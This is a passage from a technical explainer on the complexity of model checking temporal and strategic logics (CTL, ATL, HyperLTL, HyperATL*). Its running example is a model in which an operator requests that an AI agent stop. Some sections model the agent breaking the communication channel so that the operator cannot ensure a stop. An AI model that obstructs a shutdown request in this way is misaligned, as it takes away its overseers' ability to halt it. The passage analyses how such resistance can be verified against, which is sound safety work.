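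The lowest figure in the table comes from a safety track, where the best tool solved 53% of the tasks. The models in that track contain arrays, which represent memories with many cells. On models with bit vectors but no arrays, rIC3 solved 267 of 330 tasks, or 81%. The arrays may not account for the whole drop, because fewer teams entered the array track and the tasks were different. Still, the drop is much larger than any difference between safety and liveness in either competition.

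## What does it cost to check what could still happen, or what the operator could bring about?

One bad trace is enough to refute I or T, but not B, which requires that the model can still reach a stop from every reachable state. A five-state version of the stop-request model, in which the channel can fail and then never recovers, shows the difference.

| State | True variables | Successors |
|---|---|---|
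| 1 (initial) | c | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | c, r | 3 |
| 3 | c, s | 3 |
| 4 | none | 4, 5 |
| 5 | r | 4, 5 |

B is false here because no path leads from state 4 or 5 to state 3, the only state in which the agent has stopped. T is also false because the model can go from state 1 to state 5 and stay there forever, while the operator keeps requesting a stop.

Suppose the designer lets the channel recover by adding transitions from 4 and 5 to 1 and 2. B becomes true, because every state now has a path to 3. T remains false, because the larger model still has the old bad trace. Adding behaviour can never make a false trace property true, so B is not a trace property.

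In general, B is not even a hyperproperty. Suppose a seventh variable, which the traces do not record, becomes true if the agent's stopping mechanism breaks. In one model the mechanism never breaks, and the agent may stop or keep running at every step. A second model is the same except that the mechanism may break, after which the agent runs forever. Both models have the same traces, because an agent with a working mechanism may also run forever, but B is true only of the first model. A verifier therefore needs the graph of states as well as the traces to check B. The stop-request model avoids this problem because its traces record every variable.

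### Labelling the states

Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, can express B. In CTL, every temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier, either A, "on all paths from here", or E, "on some path from here" (unrelated to the example formula E). EF s means that some path leads to a stop. B is AG EF s, which means that from every state on every path, some path leads to a stop.

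Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave an algorithm that starts with the shortest subformulas and labels each state with those that are true there. AG f means the same as ¬EF ¬f, so B needs only two searches. On the five-state model without recovery, they go as follows:

1. State 3 gets the label s.
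2. To find the states where EF s is true, the program follows transitions backwards from 3. State 2 leads to 3, and 1 leads to 2, so 1, 2 and 3 get the label. No other state leads to any of these.
3. States 4 and 5 did not get the label, so ¬EF s is true there.
4. A second backward search, from 4 and 5, finds the states from which the model can get into trouble. It adds only state 1.
5. AG EF s is true in the remaining states, 2 and 3. It is false in the initial state, so B is false.

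Each subformula needs at most one search, and each search handles every transition at most once, so the total time is proportional to |K| × |φ|. For LTL the bound was |K| × 2^O(|φ|).

Checking CTL takes less computation than checking LTL because every temporal operator in CTL comes with a new choice of path. Each subformula is therefore true or false in a state, whatever path the model takes next, and the verifier needs only one bit per state to record which. For LTL, the verifier has to track all the conditions still open on a path, as in the Hamiltonian path example.

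For the same reason, CTL cannot express some useful conditions, such as "on every path where the channel works infinitely often, the agent eventually stops". Clarke and colleagues handled such assumptions, called fairness constraints, by letting the path quantifiers range only over fair paths, which did not change the complexity of their algorithm. CTL model checking on explicit models is P-complete, and *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* concludes that running it on many processors is unlikely to speed it up much.

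On succinct models the problem is PSPACE-complete, like checking invariants and LTL formulas. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) credits this result to Kupferman and colleagues, who proved it for concurrent programs. Checking B needs only polynomial memory. A program can go through the 2^n states one at a time and run Savitch's search twice for each, first to check whether the model can reach the state and then whether it can reach a stop from there. Every search can reuse the same memory.

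A counterexample to T is a lasso, whereas a counterexample to B consists of a path to some state and a proof that ¬s holds in every state reachable from it. That proof can be an inductive invariant, so the tools described above for finding and checking such invariants can also help.

### Possible and enforceable outcomes

If the channel can recover, B is true of the five-state model, but that gives little assurance if the agent decides whether the channel recovers. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) distinguish "collaborative possibility", where an outcome can happen if everyone cooperates, from "adversarial possibility", where someone can bring it about whatever the others do. One of their examples is a protocol that coordinates memory access in Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer. Engineers wanted to ensure that no processor is permanently blocked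 from a memory cell, so they wrote a CTL formula to express that access always remains possible. However, the formula is true even if a processor can get access only with the help of all the others.

Expressing the stronger claim requires a model that specifies who controls which choices. In each state of a concurrent game structure, all players choose from their available moves at the same time, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A strategy specifies a player's move after each finite history. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces the path quantifiers of CTL with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of players. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F s is true in a state if the operator has a strategy that leads to a stop on every resulting trace, whatever the agent does. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on some path" when A contains all the players and "on all paths" when A is empty, so ATL includes CTL.

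The five-state model with recovery becomes a game if the operator decides whether to request a stop at the next moment and the agent decides whether the channel will then work. In states 1, 4 and 5, their choices lead to these states:

| | Agent lets the channel work | Agent makes the channel fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator requests a stop | 2 | 5 |
| Operator makes no request | 1 | 4 |

State 2 still always leads to 3, and 3 to itself.

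The algorithm for ATL also searches backward, but it uses forced predecessors. A state is a forced predecessor of a set if the operator has a move there that leads into the set whatever the agent chooses. To check ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F s, the program starts with the states where s is true and keeps adding forced predecessors until it finds no new ones.

The first round adds state 2 to the set {3}. The second round checks state 1, where a request leads to 2 if the agent lets the channel work and to 5 otherwise, and making no request leads to 1 or 4. Neither move forces the game into {2, 3}. No move from state 4 or 5 does either, so the search ends without reaching the initial state. The operator therefore cannot ensure a stop, even though B is true.

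If the designer changes the game so that the agent cannot break a working channel, a request in state 1 always leads to state 2, and the second round adds state 1 to the set. States 4 and 5 stay outside the set, but they are no longer reachable. Now ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F s is true, and the search has also found a strategy, which is to request a stop in state 1. Alur and colleagues note that strategies for ATL goals never need memory of past states. Such a strategy can serve as a certificate, because once it fixes the operator's moves, a checker only has to confirm that every path in the remaining graph leads to a stop.

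The ATL counterpart of B is ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F s, which means that the operator can ensure a stop from every reachable state. It is also true after the designer's change. Unlike a mere possibility, such an ability carries over if an engineer builds the system into a larger one, because the strategy already works against anything the other players might do.

The operator may be unable to ensure a stop even when the agent cannot prevent one. Suppose the operator and the agent each pick one of two options at the same time, and the agent stops only if the picks match. Neither has a strategy that guarantees its preferred result, which is a match for the operator and a mismatch for the agent. If they take turns instead, one of them always has a winning strategy.

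### What the game adds to the cost

Checking an ATL formula φ on an explicit model takes time proportional to m × |φ|, where m is the number of transitions, counting every combination of moves in every state, and |φ| is the length of the formula. The bound for CTL has the same form. For a fixed formula, the two differ slightly in theory, because CTL is in NL and ATL is P-complete. A nondeterministic machine can guess a path one state at a time, but for a game it has to consider all the agent's possible replies.

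The bound is less reassuring when there are many players, because 30 players with two moves each have more than a billion combinations of moves in a single state. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* shows that if the number of players is not fixed and a Boolean function gives the transitions, the problem is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, a class between NP and PSPACE.

The gap is wider on succinct models. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that checking ATL on them is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of n. EXPTIME lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE and is provably larger than P, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals PSPACE. If a formula is only about what players can ensure at the next moment, the problem drops back to PSPACE.

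These results hold for a simple modelling language in which each player controls its own variables. Alur and colleagues note that in richer languages, even one step of the search for forced predecessors may require nondeterministic exponential time.

In ATL, each strategy quantifier applies to a single temporal operator. A larger logic, ATL*, allows any LTL formula as the goal. For example, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ (G F c → F s) means that the operator can ensure a stop if the channel works infinitely often. This is true in the original game, where the agent can break the channel, because the operator can request a stop at every moment and the request gets through as soon as the agent lets the channel work.

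ATL* model checking is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. One exponential comes from translating the goal into an automaton, as for LTL, and the other comes from making that automaton deterministic. In the search for a single bad trace, the automaton could guess that a request would never lead to a stop. In a game, whether such a guess is right depends on moves the other players have not made yet, so the automaton must track the goal without guessing.

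Alur and colleagues give the time as m^(2^O(|φ|)). For a fixed goal this is polynomial in m, but the degree can grow exponentially with the length of the goal. On a succinct model, m is exponential in n, so the time is roughly 2^(n × 2^O(|φ|)), which is still only doubly exponential.

| Logic | Explicit model, fixed formula | Explicit model, formula in the input | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|---|
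| CTL | NL-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | P-complete | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The entries for ATL and ATL* assume a fixed number of players. Some goals do not need the full power of ATL*. For example, the assumption that the agent lets the channel work infinitely often is a simple fairness constraint, and checking an ATL formula with w such constraints takes time proportional to m² × w³ × |φ|.

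### Players who see only part of the state

So far the operator has seen the whole state. Suppose instead that there are two stop buttons, only one of them works, and the operator cannot see which. One of the buttons works in every state, but a strategy can use only what the operator observes, so it must choose the same move after any two histories that look the same to the operator. An operator with one press therefore cannot ensure a stop. With two presses, the operator can press the left button and, if nothing happens, press the right one, which requires remembering the first press.

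Alur and colleagues prove that ATL model checking is EXPTIME-complete for a single player who remembers everything (perfect recall), even with explicit models and a fixed formula. The player must track the set of states that fit the observations so far, and a model with 64 states has 2^64 subsets of states.

If two players with different views have to cooperate, and both have perfect recall, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Alur and colleagues based this result on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first published proof.

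The proof turns any Turing machine into a game in which two players try to keep a third from driving the game into an error state. At any moment, the game's possible histories represent the cells of the machine's tape and the gaps between them. Each of the two players is unable to distinguish certain neighbouring histories, and these are different pairs for each player. Since a player has to make the same move in histories that look alike, the players' moves carry information from one cell to the next, as the machine's head does. The two players can avoid the error state forever exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

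There are two ways to restore decidability. One is to restrict what the players observe. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is decidable in cases such as hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. The other is to consider only memoryless strategies, which choose a move from the present observation alone. A finite model has finitely many of these, so a program can try them all. *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete* (Jamroga and Dix) places this version in ∆P2, a class just above NP. It contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

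A memoryless strategy is enough to prove a claim such as ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F s, because an operator with memory can follow it too. If no memoryless strategy exists, the claim may still be true. For example, the operator with two buttons has no memoryless strategy if the situation looks the same before each press, but does have a strategy that uses memory.

### Comparing strategies and comparing traces

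Strategy Logic has variables for strategies and quantifies over them, so it can express that nobody would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. ATL* cannot express this because it cannot refer to the same strategy twice. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) proves that model checking Strategy Logic on concurrent games is decidable. The problem is nonelementary for the full logic and 2EXPTIME-complete, as for ATL*, for formulas with only one goal.

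HyperATL* instead joins strategies to the trace variables of HyperLTL. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL*, write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π to mean that the players in A have a strategy such that every resulting trace, taken as π, satisfies the rest of the formula. The following variant of E gives the operator the power to make the difference:

∀π. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩π'. G(e_π ↔ e_π') → F ¬(s_π ↔ s_π')

For every trace π, the operator must have a strategy that makes the agent's stopping in π' differ from its stopping in π at some moment, provided that outside events are the same in both. The strategy has to work against every behaviour of the agent, whereas E only requires that a suitable trace exist in the model, even if it's one where the agent happens to behave conveniently. The operator knows all of π in advance but only the past of π'.

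Whether a formula is true can depend on what a player knows about the future. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a program in which a scheduler repeatedly chooses between two subprograms, each of which reads the next secret number. One leaks information if the number is odd, the other if it is even. The program satisfies a standard confidentiality formula in HyperLTL, because "there exists" can be satisfied by a trace on which the scheduler always happens to choose the safe subprogram. A real scheduler does not know the next number, so it cannot avoid leaks, and a HyperATL* formula that requires the scheduler to have a strategy for avoiding them is false for this program.

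Each strategic quantifier can add two exponentials, because the verifier again has to make an automaton deterministic. A formula that starts with p strategic quantifiers and q ordinary ones takes time bounded by a tower of 2p + q exponentials in its length. With p = 1 and q = 0, this gives the bound for ATL*, a tower of two. The bound for the variant of E is a tower of three. When the variant of E is fixed, the bound is still exponential in the size of an explicit model, whereas for a fixed ATL* formula it was polynomial. The extra exponential comes from the outer "for all", which makes the verifier convert an automaton that already contains the model's states.

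*On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023), a later paper by the same two authors, extends the logic so that it can also require several players to follow the same strategy. The extended logic can express, for example, that one coalition can reach a goal sooner than another. Its model checking is still decidable, and the two have built a tool for it, HyMASMC.

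HyperATL* is decidable partly because it handles quantifiers one at a time, with each strategy chosen after the outer traces are fixed. It cannot express that a single operator strategy makes all the outcomes, taken together, satisfy a hyperproperty such as U. Beutner and Finkbeiner point out that any logic that could express this in general could also express whether a system satisfying a given hyperproperty can be built, which is undecidable even for very simple kinds of formula.

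## What does it cost to compare traces when every quantifier is "for all"?

U requires the agent to act the same way on any two traces at least until the operator's requests differ, so a violation always consists of two runs. To find a violation, a verifier can run two copies of the model side by side and treat the pair as a single model. This construction, called self-composition, comes from work on information leaks in programs, including a 2004 paper by Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk.

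Each state of the joint model is a pair of states of the stop-request model, so the joint model has at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 states. It has 12 variables, six for each copy, and each of its traces is a pair of traces of the original. The part of U after the quantifiers, (a_π ↔ a_π') W ¬(r_π ↔ r_π'), is therefore an ordinary LTL formula about the joint model. U holds in the original exactly when this formula holds in the joint model, so one LTL check is enough.

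For U the check is even simpler. U fails exactly when the two actions differ at some position and the requests have agreed at every position up to and including that one. A monitor needs one bit to record whether the requests have ever differed. With that bit, U becomes an invariant of a model with 13 variables, namely that the two actions are the same if the requests have never differed.

In the three-state model with the traces p and q, both copies start in the same state. After one step, the first copy can be on p and the second on q. This joint state is bad, so the search finds the violation, and the engineer can see both runs in the path to it.

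A proof can also be short. Suppose the agent stops for good one step after the first request, and takes action a exactly when it has not stopped and the operator is not requesting a stop. Then the condition "either the requests have differed, or both copies have the same value of s" is inductive on the pair. This condition only relates the two copies to each other, without mentioning c, m or e or describing which states are reachable.

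### More than two traces

Checking a formula with t "for all" quantifiers requires t copies of the model, combined into a joint model. If the model is explicit, the joint model has up to |K|^t states and transitions. If it is succinct with n variables, the joint model has t × n variables. *Automata-Based Software Model Checking of Hyperproperties* (2023) uses the same construction for software, giving each copy of the program its own inputs and memory cells.

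| Traces compared | Joint states of the stop-request model | Time at a billion states per second | Variables if the original model has 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | less than a millionth of a second | 100 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4 millionths of a second | 200 |
| 3 | 262,144 | 0.3 thousandths of a second | 300 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1 second | 500 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years | 1,000 |

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation shows up in finite prefixes of at most k traces, where k counts traces, not alternations. U is a 2-safety hyperproperty. Self-composition turns any k-safety hyperproperty into a safety property of k copies of the model, so a verifier can use monitors, inductive invariants and IC3 as before. Other formulas lead to a liveness check on the joint model. One example requires that on any two traces with the same requests throughout, the agent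 eventually stops on both or on neither.

Comparing traces with only "for all" quantifiers does not raise the complexity class. With t quantifiers, the nondeterministic machine that guesses a path has to store t states at a time instead of one, which takes about t × log N bits for a model with N states. If the formula is fixed, t is a constant, and the problem stays in NL. On a succinct model, a joint state takes t × n bits, which is polynomial even if t is not fixed, because a formula with t quantifiers is at least t symbols long. In *Algorithms for Model Checking HyperLTL and HyperCTL∗* (2015), Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez proved that checking alternation-free formulas is NL-complete in the size of an explicit model and PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula. Both results match those for LTL, the special case with one quantifier.

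In practice, running time rises steeply with the number of traces compared, which the complexity classes don't show. Checking an explicit model takes time of about |K|^t × 2^O(|φ|), where t is the number of traces, so the time is polynomial in |K| with degree t. A model with a million states has 10^12 pairs of states and 10^18 triples. A program that can list the states in a second would need more than 11 days to list the pairs and about 30,000 years to list the triples.

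Formulas with only "there exists" quantifiers are as hard to check as those with only "for all" quantifiers, because negation turns one kind into the other. Self-composition is not enough to check formulas that mix the two, such as those expressing the confidentiality policies noninference and generalized noninterference.

### Checking pairs in practice

Observational determinism is a confidentiality policy that requires any two traces with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. If i is the public input and o the public output, one version is:

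∀π∀π'. G(i_π ↔ i_π') → G(o_π ↔ o_π')

Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that violates the policy by setting a public variable to 1 if a secret number is 0, and to 0 otherwise. Another of their programs only counts a secret number down to zero. It satisfies the policy, but anyone who can time it learns the secret. A pairwise check covers only the outputs that the specification mentions.

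U has a similar form, with the operator's requests as the input and the agent's action as the output, but it uses "weak until". This affects how much computation verification takes, because a finite pair of runs can refute U but not the version with G, where the inputs might still differ later. If a system accepts every input at every moment and responds deterministically, the two forms are equivalent, since inputs that have agreed so far can always continue to agree.

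The minimum distance of an error-correcting code is also a property of pairs. The Hamming distance between two code words is the number of places where they differ. If every two code words differ in at least three places, a receiver can correct one flipped bit, because the damaged word is still closer to the original than to any other code word. The HyperLTL formula requires that any two traces whose inputs differ at some moment have outputs that differ in at least d places. A monitor checks this by counting differences up to d. A larger d makes the formula longer, but it still compares only two traces at a time.

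Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez built self-composition into MCHyper, a tool for circuits. MCHyper takes a circuit and a formula with t quantifiers, builds a new circuit containing t copies of the original and a monitor, and passes it to an ordinary hardware model checker. The number of latches (one-bit memory cells) in the new circuit is at most t times the original number, plus the length of the formula. The earlier prototype by Clarkson and colleagues had handled models with up to ten states. The table gives some of MCHyper's 2015 results on a 2.6 GHz Core i5 processor, with the time of the fastest method.

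| Circuit | Latches | Property of pairs | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2C bus master | 254 | With writing disabled, the controller's inputs do not affect the bus | holds | 1.4 s |
| Ethernet core | 21,093 | The input data do not affect the output | violated | 6.3 s |
| Bakery protocol, seven processes | 136 | Swapping the roles of two processes swaps what happens to them | holds | 313 s |
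| Hamming encoder | 27 | Code words differ in at least three places | holds | 1.3 s |

The Ethernet result is less impressive than the size of the circuit suggests, because MCHyper only had to find a counterexample to a property that nobody expected to hold. The largest circuit for which it proved a property was the bus master for I2C, a common way to connect chips. I2C has no security features, and its use in German public health insurance smart cards led to attacks. Two copies of the bus master have 508 latches and so up to 10^153 joint states, yet the proof took little more than a second.

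The form of a specification can strongly affect how long verification takes. For the Bakery protocol, which decides whose turn it is to use a shared resource, replacing an implication like the one in observational determinism with "weak until", as in U, significantly reduced verification times, and the tool could then handle seven processes.

### When the number of traces grows

Many useful programs cannot satisfy a strict version of these policies. A password checker, for example, reveals something about the password whenever it reports whether a guess was right. Quantitative information flow policies instead limit how much a program may reveal. For a deterministic program whose secret is uniformly distributed, a limit of c bits means that no 2^c + 1 traces have the same public inputs but pairwise different public outputs.

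A similar weakening of U would allow at most 2^c different sequences of actions for each sequence of requests, so that monitoring and outside events could affect the agent a little. With c = 0, this is essentially U itself, and a verifier has to compare two traces. With c = 3, it has to compare nine traces, which means 54 variables and up to 1.8 × 10^16 joint states. With c = 10, it has to compare 1,025 traces, with 6,150 variables. The problem is still in PSPACE relative to the length of the formula, but that length is exponential in c.

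In the I2C case study, MCHyper verified that three bits of the address reach the bus, but it timed out when checking an upper limit of about 3.17 bits, which requires roughly ten copies of the circuit.

The algorithm in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah, 2019) avoids the extra copies by fixing one reference trace and counting the different output sequences that can occur with the same inputs. It needs only two copies of the model, one for the reference trace and one for the trace it is counting, plus a counter. Counting to 2^c takes only about c bits.

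Since traces are infinite, there may be infinitely many output sequences, so the algorithm checks for this first. It looks for a loop in the joint model that can reach a different loop, where the inputs stay the same but the outputs differ. The model can repeat the first loop any number of times before moving to the second, and each number of repetitions gives a new output sequence. If no such pair of loops exists, the number of sequences is finite, and the algorithm can count them from prefixes of limited length.

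The counting method needs memory logarithmic in the limit 2^c and polynomial in the size of an explicit model. For a small, fixed c, self-composition has the better bound, because it needs only logarithmic memory in the size of the model. Counting becomes the better choice as c grows. The table shows both methods' running times on an eight-bit passcode checker with nine latches, under a one-hour time limit.

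| Bits of leakage in the specification | Traces compared by MCHyper | MCHyper | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| 3 | 8 | 1.3 s | 2 s |
| 4 | 16 | 97 s | 4 s |
| 5 | 32 | time-out | 8 s |
| 6 | 64 | time-out | 335 s |
| 8 | 256 | time-out | time-out |

Thirty-two copies of the checker have 288 latches, far fewer than the two copies of the I2C master. However, the formula compares the outputs of every pair of traces, and 32 traces form 496 pairs. The specifications were all false, so these times are for finding violations. A proof could take longer.

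More recently, Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, replace "for all" with quantities such as an average or a maximum over traces and estimate them from sampled runs. The verifier then needs no joint model, but its verdict has only a statistical guarantee.

### Pairs of inputs to a neural network

A neural network that classifies images or sensor readings computes one output from each input, so it has no long runs to follow, but some of its most useful specifications still concern pairs of inputs. Global robustness requires that any two inputs that differ by at most a small amount ε get the same class, or nearly the same output. Global fairness requires the same of any two people who differ only in attributes such as sex or ethnicity. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) classifies both as 2-safety properties and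 links them to self-composition. Local robustness, the more common verification target, fixes one of the two inputs in advance, so it is a condition on single inputs.

A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with 300 ReLUs can therefore have up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive neurons, and a pair of copies up to 2^600. These are too many to check one by one, so verifiers calculate ranges that are certain to contain the true values. Calculating these ranges separately for each copy loses the connection between the two inputs. Suppose a neuron doubles an input between 0 and 1, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.01. Each output lies between 0 and 2, so the ranges alone allow a difference of 2. A verifier that tracks the difference directly calculates that it is at most 0.02.

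Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use this idea in TwoSafe, a tool presented in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They report that tools for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, whereas the previous verifier for their version of global robustness had reached only 15 ReLUs. For a network that recognises human activities from sensor data, with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, TwoSafe verified the whole input range. It also verified an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six layers of 50 ReLUs, but only over part of its input range.

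These guarantees apply only to classifications whose confidence meets a set threshold. For the aircraft network and ε = 0.001, TwoSafe took 182 seconds to show that no small change to an input can alter a classification made with at least 99% confidence. Lowering the threshold to 70% raised the time to 6,742 seconds.

Larger networks can sometimes be verified if the inputs come from a smaller region. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested their tool SABRE on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. For the image networks, both inputs had to lie in a small box around a given image, with each pixel at most 12/256 from its original value, so the result is much closer to local robustness than the name suggests. SABRE first runs RaVeN, a faster but less precise verifier, and together they solved 319 of 817 problems (39%). For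 the largest network, they solved 50 of 156 (32%), with ten minutes allowed for each problem.

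## Why does each switch between "for all" and "there exists" add an exponential?

U is false if two traces conflict, so a verifier only has to find those two. E is false if some trace has no partner, meaning that the agent has stopped at exactly the same moments on every trace with the same outside events. To show that E is false, the verifier has to find such a trace and rule out every possible partner, of which there may be infinitely many.

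Running two copies of the model side by side can show that some pair of traces fits together, but E requires a partner for every trace. The verifier also cannot build the partner one step at a time as the first trace unfolds, because the right step may depend on what the first trace does later. Suppose an outside event may or may not occur at position 10 of the first trace, but every partner has to enter one of two branches at position 1, one with the event and one without. The verifier would then have to choose a branch before the first trace shows which one will fit.

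Some well-known confidentiality policies have the same form. Let h be a secret input, l a public input and o a public output. Noninference requires that for every trace there is another with the same public inputs and outputs but a blank secret input. With "false" as the blank value, Finkbeiner writes it as:

∀π∃π'. G(¬h_π' ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π') ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π'))

An observer who sees only l and o can then never be sure that there was any secret input at all. Generalized noninterference requires every possible secret to be compatible with every possible public behaviour:

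∀π∀π'∃π''. G((h_π ↔ h_π'') ∧ (l_π' ↔ l_π'') ∧ (o_π' ↔ o_π''))

The trace π'' combines the secret input of π with the public inputs and outputs of π'. Unlike observational determinism, generalized noninterference allows outputs to vary at random. Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, satisfies it. The policy has three quantifiers but only one alternation, like noninterference and E.

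### Removing the quantifiers one at a time

The basic algorithm for formulas with alternations comes from the 2015 paper by Finkbeiner and colleagues. It removes the quantifiers one by one, starting with the innermost, and represents what remains as a Büchi automaton. Since "for all" means the same as "there is no exception", the algorithm needs only a method for removing "there exists" and a method for negation. It begins by negating the whole formula. The negation of E is:

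∃π ¬∃π'. G(e_π ↔ e_π') ∧ F ¬(s_π ↔ s_π')

In words, some trace has no partner. The algorithm then takes five steps.

1. **Automaton.** It translates the part after the quantifiers into a Büchi automaton that reads two traces at once. Two states are enough. The automaton stays in "same" while the agent's stopping agrees on the two traces, and moves to "different", the accepting state, when it first disagrees. Neither state has a move for a position where the outside events differ.
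2. **Product.** The second trace has to be a trace of the model, so the algorithm pairs each automaton state with the model state that the second trace has reached. For the stop-request model, this gives at most 2 × 64 = 128 states.
3. **Projection.** It deletes the second trace from the automaton's input. The new automaton reads only π and guesses a partner as it goes, so it accepts π exactly when π has a partner.
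4. **Complementation.** It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences the previous one rejects, which are those without a partner.
5. **Emptiness check.** It combines this automaton with the model, so that π is also a trace of the model, and searches for a reachable accepting loop, as in LTL model checking. If there is a loop, it gives a trace without a partner, and E is false. Otherwise E is true.

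The products in steps 2 and 5 each multiply the number of states by at most 64, and projection adds none. The exponential comes from complementation. The automaton from step 1 is deterministic, so it would be easy to complement, but projection makes it nondeterministic. A nondeterministic automaton accepts an input if at least one of its runs accepts. Its complement must accept only if all of those runs fail, so it has to track all of them at once.

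### Following every candidate

For example, in a model with four states, an outside event may occur once, and the agent then stops for good, either at the next moment or the one after.

| State | True variables | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | c | 1, 2 |
| 2 | c, e | 3, 4 |
| 3 | c, s | 3 |
| 4 | c | 3 |

For each trace, the complement automaton keeps a set of candidate partners. It records only the state each candidate has reached and whether the candidate's stopping has differed from the trace's so far.

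| Position | Trace through 1, 2, 3, 3, … | Trace through 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 same | 1 same |
| 1 | 2 same | 1 same |
| 2 | 3 same, 4 different | 1 same |
| 3 and after | 3 same, 3 different | 1 same |

The trace in the middle column has a partner, which passes through states 1, 2 and 4 and then stays in state 3 forever. The partner has the same event, but the agent stops one moment later. The trace in the right-hand column has no partner. Any candidate that moves to state 2 is ruled out because the event occurs there and not on the original trace, which leaves only the trace itself. E is therefore false, since without an outside event the agent never stops in this model.

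Complementation for finite sequences only requires tracking the set, and an automaton with n states has 2^n possible sets, but this is not enough for infinite traces. Suppose the designer adds a state 5, in which c and s are true, with transitions from 1 to 5 and from 5 to 2. The agent can now stop for a moment, but an outside event always follows. On the trace that stays in state 1, the set contains "5 different" at every position from 1 on. However, each such candidate drops out one step later, when its event occurs, and a new one replaces it. No "different" candidate lasts, so the trace still has no partner.

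To handle this, the complement automaton marks the "different" candidates in the current set and passes the marks on to their successors. When no marked candidates remain, it marks all the current "different" candidates and starts again. A trace has no partner exactly when this restart happens infinitely often. In a model with 64 states, each state can be absent or present as "same", and absent, present or marked as "different". With these six combinations per state, the complement has at most 6^64, or about 6 × 10^49, states.

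E is a fairly easy case, because a candidate that has become "different" stays that way. In other Büchi automata, a run can enter and leave the accepting states any number of times, so the complement needs to store a number for each candidate in addition to the marks. In 2006 Qiqi Yan proved that some automata with n states have no complement with fewer than about (0.76n)^n states, which is about 3 × 10^254 for n = 128. Sven Schewe gave a construction in 2009 that comes within a factor of about n² of this bound.

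Using alternating automata moves the exponential from complementation to projection. An alternating automaton can start several runs at once and require all of them to succeed. To complement one, an algorithm essentially swaps "and" with "or", and the number of states grows only quadratically. Finkbeiner and colleagues use these automata, but projection does not work on them directly, because the separate runs could each use a different partner, whereas ∃π' requires one partner for all of them. The algorithm therefore has to convert the automaton back into an ordinary nondeterministic one before each projection, and the result can have 2^O(n) states.

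### Another quantifier and another switch

Adding a quantifier of the same kind enlarges the search far less than adding a switch. Checking noninference on a model with 64 states requires no marks, because the condition after the quantifiers only has to hold at every position. A trace has a partner exactly when the set of candidates never becomes empty. There are 2^64 possible sets and 64 possible states of π, so the algorithm searches up to 64 × 2^64 = 2^70 combinations. Generalized noninterference has one more "for all", so the algorithm has to track the states of two traces as well as the set, which gives up to 64 × 64 × 2^64 = 2^76 combinations.

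A stronger version of E shows the effect of a second switch. E can be true because the agent merely happens to stop at different times on two traces. A designer might want to require that the operator's requests make the difference:

∀π∃π'∀π''. G(e_π ↔ e_π') ∧ (G((e_π' ↔ e_π'') ∧ (r_π' ↔ r_π'')) → F ¬(s_π ↔ s_π''))

For every trace π, there must be a trace π' with the same outside events whose requests guarantee a change in when the agent stops. Every trace π'' with those events and requests must differ from π at some moment in whether the agent stops, whatever values the other variables take.

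To check a given π and π', the algorithm looks for a π'' with the same requests and events as π' and the same stopping as π. It tracks the set of candidates for π'', which is one of 2^64 possible sets. But the algorithm also has to find a suitable π', so it must track all candidates for π' at once. Each candidate for π' combines a model state with a set of candidates for π'', which gives 64 × 2^64 = 2^70 possibilities. There are about 2^(2^70) sets of these candidates, a number with more than 3 × 10^20 digits. Recording which candidates are in the current set could take 2^70 bits, or about 150 million terabytes, for a model with only 64 states.

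In longer formulas, the algorithm can guess all the traces for a block of quantifiers of the same kind together, but at each switch it has to complement the automaton built for the inner quantifiers. That automaton already includes the sets from earlier complementations, so each switch makes the new automaton exponential in the size of the previous one.

### One switch in polynomial memory

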